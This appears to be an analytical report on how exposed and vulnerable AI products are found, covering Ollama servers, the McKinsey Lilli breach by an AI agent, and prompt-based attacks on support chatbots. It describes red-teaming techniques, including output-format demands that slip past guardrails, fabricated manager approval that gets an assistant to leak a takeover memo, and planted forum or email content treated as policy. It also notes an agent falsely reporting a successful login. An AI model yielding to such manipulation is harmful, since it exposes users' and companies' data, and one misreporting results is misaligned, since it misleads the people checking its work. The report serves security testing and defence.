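Many of the servers in a raw count may be honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable servers and record attacks. Censys noticed that over half of the 21,100 hosts it found were in one part of Amazon's cloud, and that more than 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services each. Real servers rarely offer that many, and no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. Censys therefore removed every host with more than 45 services, which cut its count in half.

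That cutoff is a sensible guess, but it would miss a decoy that imitated only Ollama. LeakIX doesn't mention removing decoys, and Amazon's network is at the top of its list.

Other servers are real but contain little worth stealing. SentinelLABS classified 56% of the hosts it found as being on telecom networks, which include home internet connections, though another classification method gave 32%. About 87% of the running models that Censys measured were smaller than 10 gigabytes, small enough for many gaming PCs to run. Intruders can still use a hobbyist's electricity and computing time, but they probably won't find customer data.

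Some owners want strangers to use their models. Marr found many chatbots, not all of them Ollama servers, that companies had clearly built to answer questions on their public websites, with sound safeguards. A university or a generous hobbyist might well share an Ollama server on purpose too, and a scanner would get the same reply from it as from one left open by accident.

Some of the rest are surely real victims. One server answered Marr's "Hello" by offering help with anxiety and sleep problems, and another introduced itself as an assistant connected to a company's cloud management systems. Marr stopped there for ethical reasons. As insecurestack notes, nobody can tell from outside whether a server is a student's side project or handles customers' data for a regulated company.

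### Whether the missing login is Ollama's fault

LeakIX makes the strongest case against Ollama. Users have asked for a login since October 2023, and several have written the code for one. Ollama's founder rejected one such contribution in September 2024, writing, "we suggest doing this with a proxy in front of Ollama". A proxy is a separate program that receives requests first and can require a password.

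LeakIX says ordinary Ollama users won't set up protection themselves. They follow a quick guide and change the listening address so they can use the model from another machine. Ollama doesn't warn them when they do this. LeakIX calls Ollama's refusal to add a login "negligence" and thinks a single setting and about 20 lines of code would fix the problem.

Ollama argues that its software is safe until somebody changes it. The founder wanted to keep the program focused on running models and leave login to proxies, which already provide the many kinds people need. In 2024, Oligo reported that strangers could steal or replace models. The maintainers disputed both reports and said they recommended filtering which parts of the API outsiders could reach. The four other flaws Oligo reported received CVEs, but these two didn't.

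Ollama's documentation and GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a public record of the Bleeding Llama flaw, both give Ollama's default address as 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from the same machine. Cyera, the company that discovered the flaw, wrote that Ollama listens on all networks by default, which would badly weaken Ollama's defence if it were true. Cyera may have been thinking of Docker, a program that runs other software in self-contained packages. One of the Docker commands in Ollama's documentation opens Ollama's port, and Docker opens ports on every network unless the user specifies an address. Someone who copies that command onto a cloud server can expose a model to the internet without changing Ollama's settings.

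Two of LeakIX's arguments are weaker than they look. It compares Ollama with the databases Redis and MongoDB, whose makers tightened their defaults after attackers broke into thousands of open servers. But by LeakIX's own account, both databases originally accepted connections from any network, which Ollama outside Docker doesn't do. LeakIX's count of 12,269 open servers also doesn't prove its claim that "nobody" adds a proxy, because a search for open servers leaves out everyone who did add one.

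Security companies also disagree on how serious an open server is. insecurestack reports that Tenable's scanner gives it 10.0 out of 10. Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a rule that alerts owners when an outside address connects to their server, rates it "medium". The ratings differ partly because Elastic's rule also goes off when the outside address belongs to the owner.

The missing login seems to be a real weakness in Ollama's design. A careful person who wants to use a model from another room has no simple way to protect it, and Ollama's makers have known this for three years. Oligo suggested putting the functions for managing models on a separate port, as two competing programs do. Strangers could then still run the models on a carelessly opened server, but not delete or steal them.

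But this is a single weakness, which anyone can learn about from Ollama's documentation without scanning. Each open server is an owner's mistake that the weakness made easier. A survey that found 12,269 open servers usefully shows how often owners make that mistake, but it didn't find 12,269 flaws in AI products. The scanner's warning is just as valuable to an owner whoever is to blame.

### Bleeding Llama

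Bleeding Llama is clearly a product flaw, because the error is in Ollama's own code. A model file lists the size of its data, and Ollama didn't check this figure when it converted an uploaded model to another format. If the listed size was far too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of its memory and saved what it read in the new model. An attacker could then retrieve that model through Ollama's ordinary function for publishing models.

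Cyera's full report, *Bleeding Llama*, describes a demonstration in which three people chatted with a model. The stolen memory included their messages, system prompts, and settings where people often keep API keys. Ollama doesn't store chats, but they pass through its memory, so the flaw made an open server much more like an open database.

Cyera's finding also supported LeakIX's best argument, made three months before Cyera published, that without a login, strangers could exploit every future flaw in Ollama on any open server. A login wouldn't have removed this flaw, and in a large company any employee with a password could still have read colleagues' messages, but the login would have kept out everyone else.

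The flaw would have been hard for an outside tool to find. Open servers were reachable and the attack needed no account, so two of the four conditions held. But the tool would have had to build a model file with a false size, upload it and request a particular conversion. Exposure scanners don't send anything like that, and prompt probers send only text. The server's reply would not have helped much either, because the stolen data went into a file, which the tool would have had to collect through its own server.

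A tool's best chance of finding this flaw would have been to crash Ollama. In 2024 Oligo found that a damaged model file of four bytes could crash an older version. A program that uploaded thousands of damaged files to its own copy of Ollama might have caused a crash here too. A crash would have been a useful hint, but it wouldn't have shown that strangers could read the memory. The flaw is therefore *partly visible* for discovery.

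Cyera's report traces the flaw through Ollama's source code, which contained a much better clue. The Go language normally stops a program from reading outside its own data, but developers can switch this protection off. Cyera noticed that Ollama's developers had done so in only one place, the code that contained the flaw.

A scan can identify a server with a known flaw from its version number alone. Oligo used version numbers in 2024 to estimate that one in four servers had the flaws it reported. LeakIX used them to find about 1,000 servers still vulnerable to a different flaw from 2024, which lets attackers take over the machine. Girnus and colleagues found that most owners install Ollama once and never update it, so such scans will keep finding old copies for years.

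Scanners had no public record of which Ollama versions to flag for Bleeding Llama until the CVE appeared on 1 May 2026, about nine weeks after Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. During those weeks, attackers could study the fix in Ollama's public code. Cyera had warned Ollama that users wouldn't know the update was urgent. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA judged on 4 May that attackers could automate the attack, which is far easier than automating the work of discovering the flaw.

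A similar memory leak in Ollama shows that even getting a flaw recognised can take a long time. Snoke (2026), writing for the coordination centre CERT/CC, credits Jeremy Brown with detecting it through AI-assisted research. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera reported Bleeding Llama, and had received no statement from the company by late April. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) listed no public Nuclei template for the flaw in November. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5757* lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, so a scanner that relies on version numbers can't determine which later versions are safe.

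## Whether an automated tool would have found them, or only a skilled person

In February 2026 an AI agent broke into an internal chatbot at the consulting firm McKinsey with almost no human help. Testers at Quarkslab needed both a prompt-probing tool and a change of approach to get internal data out of a support assistant. Inti De Ceukelaire of the bug bounty company Intigriti earned over $50,000 from flaws in customer-service chatbots without running a scanner. All three worked from outside, so the cases show fairly well which parts of the search a program can do and which still need a person with a good idea.

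### McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey's more than 43,000 employees use a platform called Lilli to chat with a language model and search the firm's documents. The start-up CodeWall gave its AI agent a domain name and no login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found Lilli's API documentation open to the public. The documentation listed over 200 routes, and 22 of them worked without a login. One of those 22 routes saved users' searches to a database.

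That route had an SQL injection flaw in an unusual place. Each request to it contained field names and values, such as the name "query" and the words somebody had searched for. Lilli's code handled the values safely but pasted the field names straight into the database command. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the names it had sent. It couldn't see the command, so it made 15 more attempts, using each error message to work out more of the command's structure, until it got real data back. The attack took about two hours. According to The Stack, a technology news site, it cost $20 in tokens, the units AI companies bill by.

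CodeWall also ran ZAP, a free and widely used web scanner, and it didn't find the flaw. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed it for more than two years. All this evidence comes from a company that sells an alternative to these tools, and CodeWall doesn't explain how it configured ZAP. But a plausible reason for the failure is that most testing tools vary the values in a request and leave the field names alone, as the security analyst Edward Kiledjian notes in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (2026).

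Three of the four conditions therefore held even for an ordinary scanner: the route was reachable, it needed no account, and the error messages contained plenty that a success check could detect. The fourth condition, the right request, was missing. A scanner could still have reported the public documentation and the open routes, which would have been a good hint, so the flaw was *partly visible* to conventional tools. CodeWall's agent did find the flaw, so it also counts as *found by a tool*.

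CodeWall says 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts were accessible this way. The same database held Lilli's system prompts. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten them, changing the advice Lilli gave to every consultant. McKinsey confirmed the flaw in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) and said it had fixed the problem within hours. It also said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

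As Kiledjian points out, both accounts could be true. CodeWall describes what an attacker could have reached, while McKinsey describes what its investigators could tell someone had read. CodeWall's totals may just be row counts, since it published no proof that its agent retrieved the records. McKinsey's denial covers only client data. CodeWall says its agent read some employees' search histories, and consultants presumably run some searches for client work.

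CodeWall says no human was in the loop and that the agent itself suggested McKinsey as a target. Price described a slightly larger human role to The Stack, saying he had asked a model for high-profile organisations that publish rules for reporting flaws. He regards such rules as permission to test. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed that McKinsey's rules covered Lilli. CodeWall reports one success but doesn't say how many other targets its agent had tried, so the case shows that an agent can find such a flaw but not how often.

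### Quarkslab's support assistant

With their customer's permission, Quarkslab's testers attacked a version of the assistant that was not yet in use. El Yadini counts more than 200 attempts, including the 129 early failures in which the testers asked the assistant about itself. PyRIT sent the assistant series of prompts and ran longer conversations with it. The testers inspected the replies for signs of misbehaviour, then replayed promising messages by hand in fresh sessions until they worked reliably.

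The testers had to think of a different kind of message, one that dictated the form of the assistant's answer instead of asking for information about the assistant. El Yadini's laboratory copy shows the effect. The assistant replies in prose to a normal question about an insurance claim, but when asked for the same thing as raw data, it passes on everything its tool returned. The guardrail in the system prompt applied to the question, which was harmless, and no program checked the answer.

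In the real engagement, the assistant revealed its agents, its tools and what it sent them, the output of its safety classifier, and internal procedures for support staff. It never revealed its system prompt. Some of the early failures had also involved unusual formats, but only as a trick to extract that prompt.

An automated scorer could easily have missed the breakthrough. If the testers had set PyRIT to look for the system prompt, its scorer would have correctly marked all 200 attempts as failures. A person had to recognise that a reply full of brackets and field names was valuable, even though it wasn't what they had been looking for. After that, a small script was enough to collect the knowledge base one subject at a time.

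The flaw was therefore *partly visible* to a prompt prober using the usual prompts. Now that Quarkslab has published the technique, anyone can add it to a prober, which could then find a similar flaw in the next assistant.

### De Ceukelaire's customer-service chatbots

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) summarises a talk that De Ceukelaire gave at the hacker conference DEF CON 34. The bounties came from a few weekends' work, without automated scanners or Burp Suite, a program testers use to intercept and change web requests.

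Many of the flaws were in how products identified users. Some support chatbots also answer email and use the sender's address to choose which account to open. An email can contain more than one address that looks like the sender's, so the mail system might approve the attacker's address while the chatbot read the victim's and opened the victim's account. In a related flaw, the mail system and the company's web server read the same address differently, so an attacker who had logged in legitimately received somebody else's data.

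Other flaws involved false information that the chatbot treated as true. Some chatbots take information from the company's website, including its forum, so they could present a stranger's comment about an invented discount code as company policy. An attacker could also send an email quoting a made-up earlier conversation, which the support staff's software then displayed as a colleague's approval of a refund.

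A tool that only sent prompts through the chat window would have been unlikely to find most of these flaws. It would also have needed mailboxes, a second customer's account, or a way to wait until the chatbot next read the forum. The oracle problem applies here too, because the replies would not have shown clearly whether something had gone wrong. For example, "Here are your billing details" is a good answer unless the wrong person receives it.

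De Ceukelaire chose not to use a scanner, but that doesn't show that scanners would have failed. One of the flaws let an attacker make the server fetch the wrong file by changing an offer number, which is an old kind of web flaw that API testers look for. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire don't break down the $50,000, so it is unclear how much came from the flaws that were hardest to find automatically. Intigriti and CodeWall both have a financial interest in this question, since Intigriti makes its money from human hackers and CodeWall hopes to make money by replacing them.

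Most of these flaws are at best *partly visible* to an automated tool run by an outsider. The product's owner could automate far more of the testing with two test accounts and a planted secret, as in the RentDesk example.

### What repetition can and can't do

Repetition is useful because a chatbot's answers vary. If an attempt works with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one works is:

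1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, and a more than 95% chance in 149. A person would find that many attempts tedious, but a program can make them quickly.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Messages in one conversation aren't, because earlier refusals stay in the model's context and may make it more likely to refuse again. Starting a new session for each attempt solves most of this problem, but it is harder to get around a block if the company shuts off the account after the tenth attempt.

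If an attack has no chance of working (p = 0), repeating it won't help. Quarkslab's early failures illustrate this. If each of the 129 attempts had had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have been about 93%. So many failures suggested that the testers needed a different approach rather than more attempts.

Suppose one idea in ten can work on a given chatbot, and a good idea works in 20% of attempts. A tester who spends 100 attempts on a single idea has only about a 10% chance of success, because most ideas never work. Trying ten ideas ten times each raises the chance to about 61%. A tool's supply of different ideas can therefore matter much more than its speed.

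Repeating an attack also multiplies the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, then 50 attempts on a chatbot with no flaw will produce at least one false alarm about 92% of the time. If a real attack works in only 1% of attempts, most of the flagged replies will be false alarms, and a person will have to read every flagged reply.

Replaying the flagged messages removes flukes, but a scorer that mistakes a certain phrase for a leak will make the same mistake every time. Stricter checks can reduce false alarms, but they can also reject real flaws. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of an agent that claims it can read any file on a server. The check could accept the server's password file as proof or, more strictly, require a program that can fetch any named file.

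### How well prompt probers judge their own results

The most detailed comparison of prompt probers, now two years old, is *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* by Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024). They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four language models, including GPT-4o. They sent about 5,000 prompts, let each tool score the replies, and then labelled more than a thousand replies by hand to see how often the tools' scorers were wrong.

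The results for jailbreak prompts, across the four models, were as follows:

| Tool | Jailbreak prompts | Success rate according to the tool | Scorer's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 39–73% | 11–17% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 7–30% | 0–16% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8–57% | 3–13% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 45–51% | 11–14% |

Brokman and colleagues concluded that garak had the best attacks. The table is weak evidence for this, because each tool sent different prompts and scored its own results. garak's scoring was worst on another kind of prompt, meant to get a model to continue an offensive text. The margin of error there reached 26%, which they equate to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

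Some of the errors were simple. One scorer treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply offering to write unethical content. Another missed a successful jailbreak because the reply lacked a colon. Language models used as judges made subtler mistakes. One identified both a refusal and the harmful information in a reply, but still counted it as a refusal. Another marked a proper refusal as a failure based on a made-up rule that the chatbot must offer users a way to report problems.

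All four tools have changed since then, so the figures describe old versions, but the underlying problem seems to remain. *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several messages, still criticises PyRIT and garak for leaving the verdict to a single general-purpose scorer.

The tools also differ in where their tests come from. *BlackIce* (2025), which presents a collection of such tools, describes garak as using predefined sets of prompts. Promptfoo, an open-source tester, generates attacks for the specific application being tested. PyRIT gives advanced users components for building their own tests. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) contrasts tools that an operator must configure with an agent that takes a goal in plain language and sets up the tests itself.

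*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better way to compare newer tools. It is a benchmark with 46 attack scenarios and ten real agent applications, which the researchers run on their own machines. A separate program checks the application's records to see whether an attack worked, whatever the tool reports. The researchers have connected Promptfoo, PyRIT, DeepTeam and Dreadnode to the benchmark. So far they have published only two test runs, both with Promptfoo, so nobody can yet say which tool finds the most flaws.

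In one run, Promptfoo had ten messages to get a coding agent to reveal a secret key. It first requested the key, and after several refusals it got the agent to use the key in a harmless connection test. When the test returned an error, Promptfoo used that as a pretext to ask for the full request. The agent refused again and never revealed the key.

The other run succeeded in five messages. An assistant called Morty served ordinary staff, while a private agent called Meeseeks held a confidential memo about a company takeover. Morty at first refused to fetch the memo's contents. Promptfoo then claimed to have a manager's approval and made up a quotation, which Morty accepted. When Morty couldn't find Meeseeks, Promptfoo told it to message Meeseeks directly. Meeseeks handed over the figures, and Morty posted them in the group chat.

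Promptfoo used each refusal to choose its next approach, which is much closer to what Quarkslab's testers did than running a fixed list of prompts. But the scenario gave Promptfoo its goal, and ordinary members of the group had no way to discover that Meeseeks existed. A real outsider would first have to learn that the memo existed and was worth stealing.

### AI agents as penetration testers

In 2025, AI agents began to compete seriously with penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report how they did it. In June, XBOW's agent reached first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, and by August it was first worldwide, according to XBOW (2025). TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* puts its output at over 1,000 reports. XBOW said the agent had made every finding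 automatically, but its staff reviewed the reports before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules. The ranking also rewards volume, so it doesn't show that the agent was better than the best humans at finding any particular flaw.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents attacked a university's network of about 8,000 machines. They all had student accounts, and part of the network required a private connection, so this was not purely a test from outside. One version of ARTEMIS, the agent that Lin and colleagues built, came second overall, and 9 of the 11 flaws it reported were real.

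The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 for a professional. The study's most quotable figure, $18 an hour, is for a different version, which came seventh and was right in only 55% of its reports.

The agents and the humans missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of Windows machines through a web page that showed the machines' screens. ARTEMIS struggled to operate the page, reported minor faults in it and moved on. It also reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned status code 200, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the humans had given up on because their browsers would not load it.

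Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. With enough help it found each of them at least once, although it needed the most detailed hints to find an SQL injection. They concluded that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but often failed to notice the pattern that indicated they were needed. Quarkslab's testers had had much the same problem.

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten practice websites with flaws copied from real incidents, including DeepSeek's open database. Each site contained a secret string, and retrieving it proved that an attack had worked. Agents using models from 2025 solved nine of the ten, and attacking the copy of DeepSeek's database cost less than a dollar per success. On three sites the agents succeeded in 30–60% of runs. By the formula above, five runs with a 30% success rate give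 an 83% chance of at least one success, so Wiz Research and Irregular reasonably counted these sites as solved.

The agents found fewer of the flaws when they were given the whole domain instead of one site and had to choose where to look, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. On one site, the flaw was a public folder called "uploads". Agents that made their own lists of folder names without that word never found it, and some moved on to cryptographic analysis.

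Wiz Research and Irregular also tried an agent on a real break-in at one of Wiz's customers. They gave it three folders that an earlier scan had found. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, mostly elaborate attacks on those folders, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched for more folders, found the login page of a program called RabbitMQ, and got in with the default user name and password in about five minutes. Wiz Research and Irregular concluded that AI keeps trying variations of one approach, while people switch to a different one.

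The comparison was a little unfair to the agent, because the investigator had watched it fail and knew what not to try. The successful search also needed very little human insight, because it consisted of a default password and a list of 350,000 folder names, both of which an ordinary scanner can try. The earlier scan had used about 60,000 names. The investigator contributed by doubting the starting point that somebody had given the agent.

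Agents have improved quickly since these tests. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reused hacking exercises from an earlier study at the research organisation RAND. In that study, people with 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder exercises, even with eight hours to try. In April 2026, Claude Code solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. However, the agent could assume that every exercise contained a flaw, which a tester of a real product can't do.

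### How agents move the line

AI agents make the most difference to the second of the four conditions for saying that a tool could have found a flaw. An ordinary scanner sends only the requests its makers wrote or gave it rules to generate. CodeWall's agent saw its own field names in an error message and wrote a new request to exploit them. Agents are also better at meeting the third condition, because they can interpret replies that no fixed rule describes, though they raise many false alarms. They are no better than scanners at reaching a server behind a firewall, and someone still has to give them a second account or a mailbox if they can't register one themselves.

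Hindsight is more likely to mislead us about agents than about conventional scanners, because anybody can look up whether a scanner had the right check at the time. An agent has no such list, and once a flaw is public, it almost always looks like something an agent might have tried. That isn't good enough evidence that an agent would have found it, since ARTEMIS could exploit flaws in the hint experiments that it didn't find by itself. A fairer standard is that an agent available at the time found the flaw, or one very like it, without hints and in a reasonable number of runs.

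| Case | What a person contributed | Grade for conventional tools | Grade for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | The kind of organisation to attack | Partly visible | Found by a tool |
| Quarkslab's assistant | The demand for raw data, and the realisation that the reply mattered | Partly visible | Untested, but probably within reach |
| De Ceukelaire's chatbots | All the ideas | Partly visible at best | Untested; many would need accounts and mailboxes |

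The date matters a lot under this standard. McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, when no agent could have done what CodeWall's did in 2026. If McKinsey's testers missed the flaw in the early years, they may have done as well as their tools allowed. By early 2026, the same report of no flaws would have offered little reassurance, even though nobody had changed the code.

Researchers could settle the question for Quarkslab's assistant by running several agents against El Yadini's existing laboratory copy, without mentioning output formats, and counting how many asked for raw data. The copy is simpler than the original, so success would be weaker evidence than failure. But if current agents regularly asked for raw data within 200 attempts, it would be hard to argue that the idea needed a person.

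## How much of the published record can be reached from an endpoint

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the published flaws in AI products an outside tool could have found. But several research teams have counted the flaws, and one has judged by hand which an attacker could exploit remotely. By a rough estimate from their numbers, exposure scanners and API testers could probably have found 11% to 44% of the recorded flaws in software built around language models, and prompt probers 1% to 5%.

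These ranges are wide. The published record consists mostly of bugs in code that people download, so it contains few of the open databases that defenders of scanning talk about and few of the attacks on hosted assistants that worry the critics.

### What the biggest count includes

Girnus and colleagues searched 330,239 CVEs by keyword and had a language model check the matches. They identified 6,086 CVEs from 2018 to 2025 that affect AI systems. Of these, 2,130 date from 2025, when they made up 4.4% of all new CVEs.

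Just over half (51.4%) of the 6,086 concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, mainly Nvidia's drivers and related software. These are mostly memory errors that help an attacker who can already run programs on a machine gain more control of it. Sending messages to a chat page wouldn't reveal them. Another 26.7% concern machine-learning frameworks such as TensorFlow, and 20.4% concern tools and applications for language models.

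One CVE can belong to several categories, so adding these percentages could count some CVEs more than once. Subtracting a single category avoids this problem. Removing the 3,127 hardware CVEs leaves 2,959.

The total depends heavily on the definition of an AI flaw. *Introducing ÆSIR*, also from TrendAI, gives 2,986 AI CVEs, with just over 1,000 in 2025. That is about half of what Girnus and colleagues counted.

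The published record also depends on where people look. The yearly number of AI CVEs nearly tripled in 2021, from 194 to 539, because Google audited TensorFlow. Something similar happened in 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects a language model to a user's files, command line and messaging apps. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 security advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May. An advisory is a public notice about a flaw, and the flaw may not have a CVE. For comparison, Girnus and colleagues found 363 CVEs for AI agents of every kind over eight years.

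According to *ASTELD* (2026), public trackers listed over 100 advisories for OpenClaw but only ten or so CVEs within five months of the agent becoming popular. Counting every OpenClaw advisory would therefore give a very different picture of AI agents from counting only CVEs.

### How many flaws need a language model

Prompt probers send messages to a model, so they can only find flaws that such messages trigger. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) counted how many recorded flaws can be triggered this way. They took 230 open-source components covered by huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, and found 2,888 flaws listed for them in three public databases. Five researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations and fixes to work out how each attack reached its target.

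They were looking for LLM-in-the-loop flaws, which an attacker can exploit only if a language model does something. They found 41, or 1.4% of the total:

- In 20 cases, a program ran code or a formula that the model had written.
- In 7, it ran a database query that the model had written.
- In 7, the model chose a tool or supplied the tool's inputs.
- In 4, a page displayed the model's output unsafely, as Lenovo's chatbot did.
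- In 3, a program mishandled structured output from the model.

Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, had the most common kind of flaw. An attacker could get an agent to include a malicious expression in its plan for searching data. Langroid then evaluated the expression, which could let the attacker run commands on the machine.

Ma, Rong and colleagues contrast such cases with a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library for language models. A malicious model file could run code as soon as somebody loaded it. The model didn't have to generate any text, so this is an ordinary software flaw in AI software.

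They also kept 75 ordinary flaws in language-model software for comparison, making 116 in all. These 75 are clearly a small selection, since *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found 431 ordinary flaws in only 77 projects. The figure of 41 in 116, or 35%, therefore can't be taken as the share of flaws in such software that need a model.

Wang and colleagues examined 529 flaws. In 24 of them (4.5%), a program trusted a model's output too much, and prompt injection could lead to something worse, such as running code or changing files. These 24 are the closest match to the 41 flaws, and their share is about three times as high as that of the 41 among the 2,888. The most likely reason is that Wang and colleagues kept only projects that directly support language models, whereas most of the 2,888 flaws had nothing to do with them.

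An even lower figure comes from the 1,229 flaws that Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) collected in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. By Ma, Rong and colleagues' count, only 11 of them (0.9%) need a model. Ma, Quan and colleagues started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, listed the libraries these applications use and the libraries those libraries use, and looked up the CVEs for every library. Some of the flaws date from 2008, long before chatbots ran on large language models. The 0.9% therefore reflects the amount of ordinary code in an AI application more than the dangers of the model.

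### Why prompt injection is 18% in one study and 1.4% in another

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, seem to contradict these low figures. They searched a year of GitHub's security advisories for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", which gave them 295. They drew 100 at random from those that affected software related to language models, and two of them labelled each with OWASP's ten risks:

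| OWASP risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have several labels.

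A label of this kind describes a way a flaw could hurt somebody, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs a model to exploit it. For example, an agent might be able to call a tool that converts web pages to text and pastes each page's address into a system command without checking it. An attacker could hide an instruction in a web page so that the agent passes the tool a malicious address, which makes prompt injection a reasonable label. But if the attacker can also call the tool directly, they can exploit the flaw without any model. Ma, Rong and colleagues excluded such flaws, along with cases where there was too little evidence to decide.

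The samples differ even more than the definitions. Shifat and colleagues removed most of the ordinary software before they drew their 100 advisories, so their percentage is of a much smaller total. If 18% also holds for the 260 advisories they drew from, about 47 involve prompt injection, which is close to the 41 flaws that Ma, Rong and colleagues found among 2,888. The match is partly luck, because the two teams counted different things over different periods, but it shows that the difference in totals could account for most of the gap between the two percentages.

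The 18% is also imprecise. With only 100 advisories, the true share in the larger group could easily be anywhere from 12% to 27%.

The sample contains no system prompt leaks, although they are among the easiest things for prompt probers to find. Shifat and colleagues suggest that people may not report them this way. That is probably right, since several big AI companies don't count such a leak as a vulnerability.

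### Why severity scores are a poor filter

An obvious way to estimate what outside tools could find is to filter the CVEs by the fields behind their CVSS scores, the standard 0-to-10 ratings of a flaw's severity. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists these fields. Three of them seem well suited to this: whether the attack works over a network, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a victim has to do something. Keeping only the flaws marked "network", "none" and "none" should leave the ones a stranger can reach.

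CVE scores aren't a very good way to estimate how many published flaws can be reached from an endpoint. Of the 6,086 AI CVEs that Girnus and colleagues found, 2,829 had no score. The score's fields also describe what it takes to exploit a flaw, which can be quite different from what it takes to notice one.

A victim usually has to open a page before a cross-site scripting attack can do any harm, so assessors mark the flaw as needing user interaction, and the filter would remove it. But a scanner can find the flaw without a victim by sending a harmless piece of code and checking whether the page returns it in a form that a browser would run. Web scanners have looked for these flaws for decades. Cross-site scripting is also the most common weakness among the 664 AI CVEs with a recorded weakness, accounting for 62 of them.

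The privileges field has a similar problem, because a free account that anyone can open counts as a privilege. The filter would therefore exclude Chat & Ask AI's open storage.

The filter can also keep flaws it should remove. Girnus and colleagues report scores of 9.8 for flaws in HunyuanVideo and HunyuanDiT, Tencent models that generate video and images. A flaw can score 9.8 only if the assessor marks it as exploitable over a network without a login or a victim's help. But the flaws TrendAI lists for these models are in the code that loads saved model data, so somebody has to load a malicious file first, which no scanner could trigger by sending a request to a chatbot.

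### The estimate for scanners and API testers

Wang and colleagues offer a better starting point because they read all 529 flaws and judged which ones an attacker could exploit remotely. The estimate below is this reference's own, calculated from their counts and one guess.

Wang and colleagues judged 233 of the 529 flaws (44%) to be remotely exploitable over a network. Exploiting most of the others presumably requires a malicious file or access to the machine.

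Nobody has published how many of the 233 need an account or a victim's help, so the estimate of half is a guess. Many of these programs have user accounts, and some of their flaws let one customer change another's data, which an outsider without an account couldn't attempt.

**A visible sign.** *AWE* (2026), a paper on automated web testing, explains that scanners based on templates excel at well-understood kinds of injection, because they can replay stored attacks and look for known patterns in the reply. They do badly when an attack takes several steps or depends on context. Wang and colleagues' classification gives a rough idea of how many flaws suit such tools:

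- 121 let a request read or write files outside the intended folder.
- 91 are injection flaws, including cross-site scripting.
- 43 mostly let a request make the server contact an address of the attacker's choice, or make it trust the wrong website.

These add up to 255 flaws, or 48% of the total. For most of them, tools have a good way to check whether an attack succeeded, such as looking for the contents of a well-known file, a measurable delay, or a connection to the tester's own server. Another 76 are access-control flaws, where the oracle problem makes success much harder to check.

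Multiplying the three shares gives the low estimate:

0.44 × 0.5 × 0.48 ≈ 0.11

So a stranger with conventional tools could have found about 11% of the flaws. If the tester has accounts, the guess of one half no longer applies and the result is about 21%. A tool that recognised every remotely exploitable flaw would find 44%.

The 11% is probably too low for these programs. Remotely exploitable flaws are almost certainly more likely than others to be the kind a web scanner can find, and multiplying the shares doesn't account for that. A flaw that lets a request read the wrong file is usually in a web route, while unsafe loading of model files often happens on a developer's own computer.

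The estimate should be lower for real products, however. The 529 flaws are in open-source programs that a tester can install and attack without restrictions. A company may run the same program behind a firewall or with the vulnerable feature switched off. "Remotely exploitable" means only that the attack works over a network if the owner hasn't blocked access.

To apply the estimate to all 6,086 AI CVEs, the hardware flaws have to come out first. That leaves 49% of the total, so every share roughly halves:

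| Tool | Share of flaws in language-model software | Share of all AI CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner and API tester, no account | 11% | 5% |
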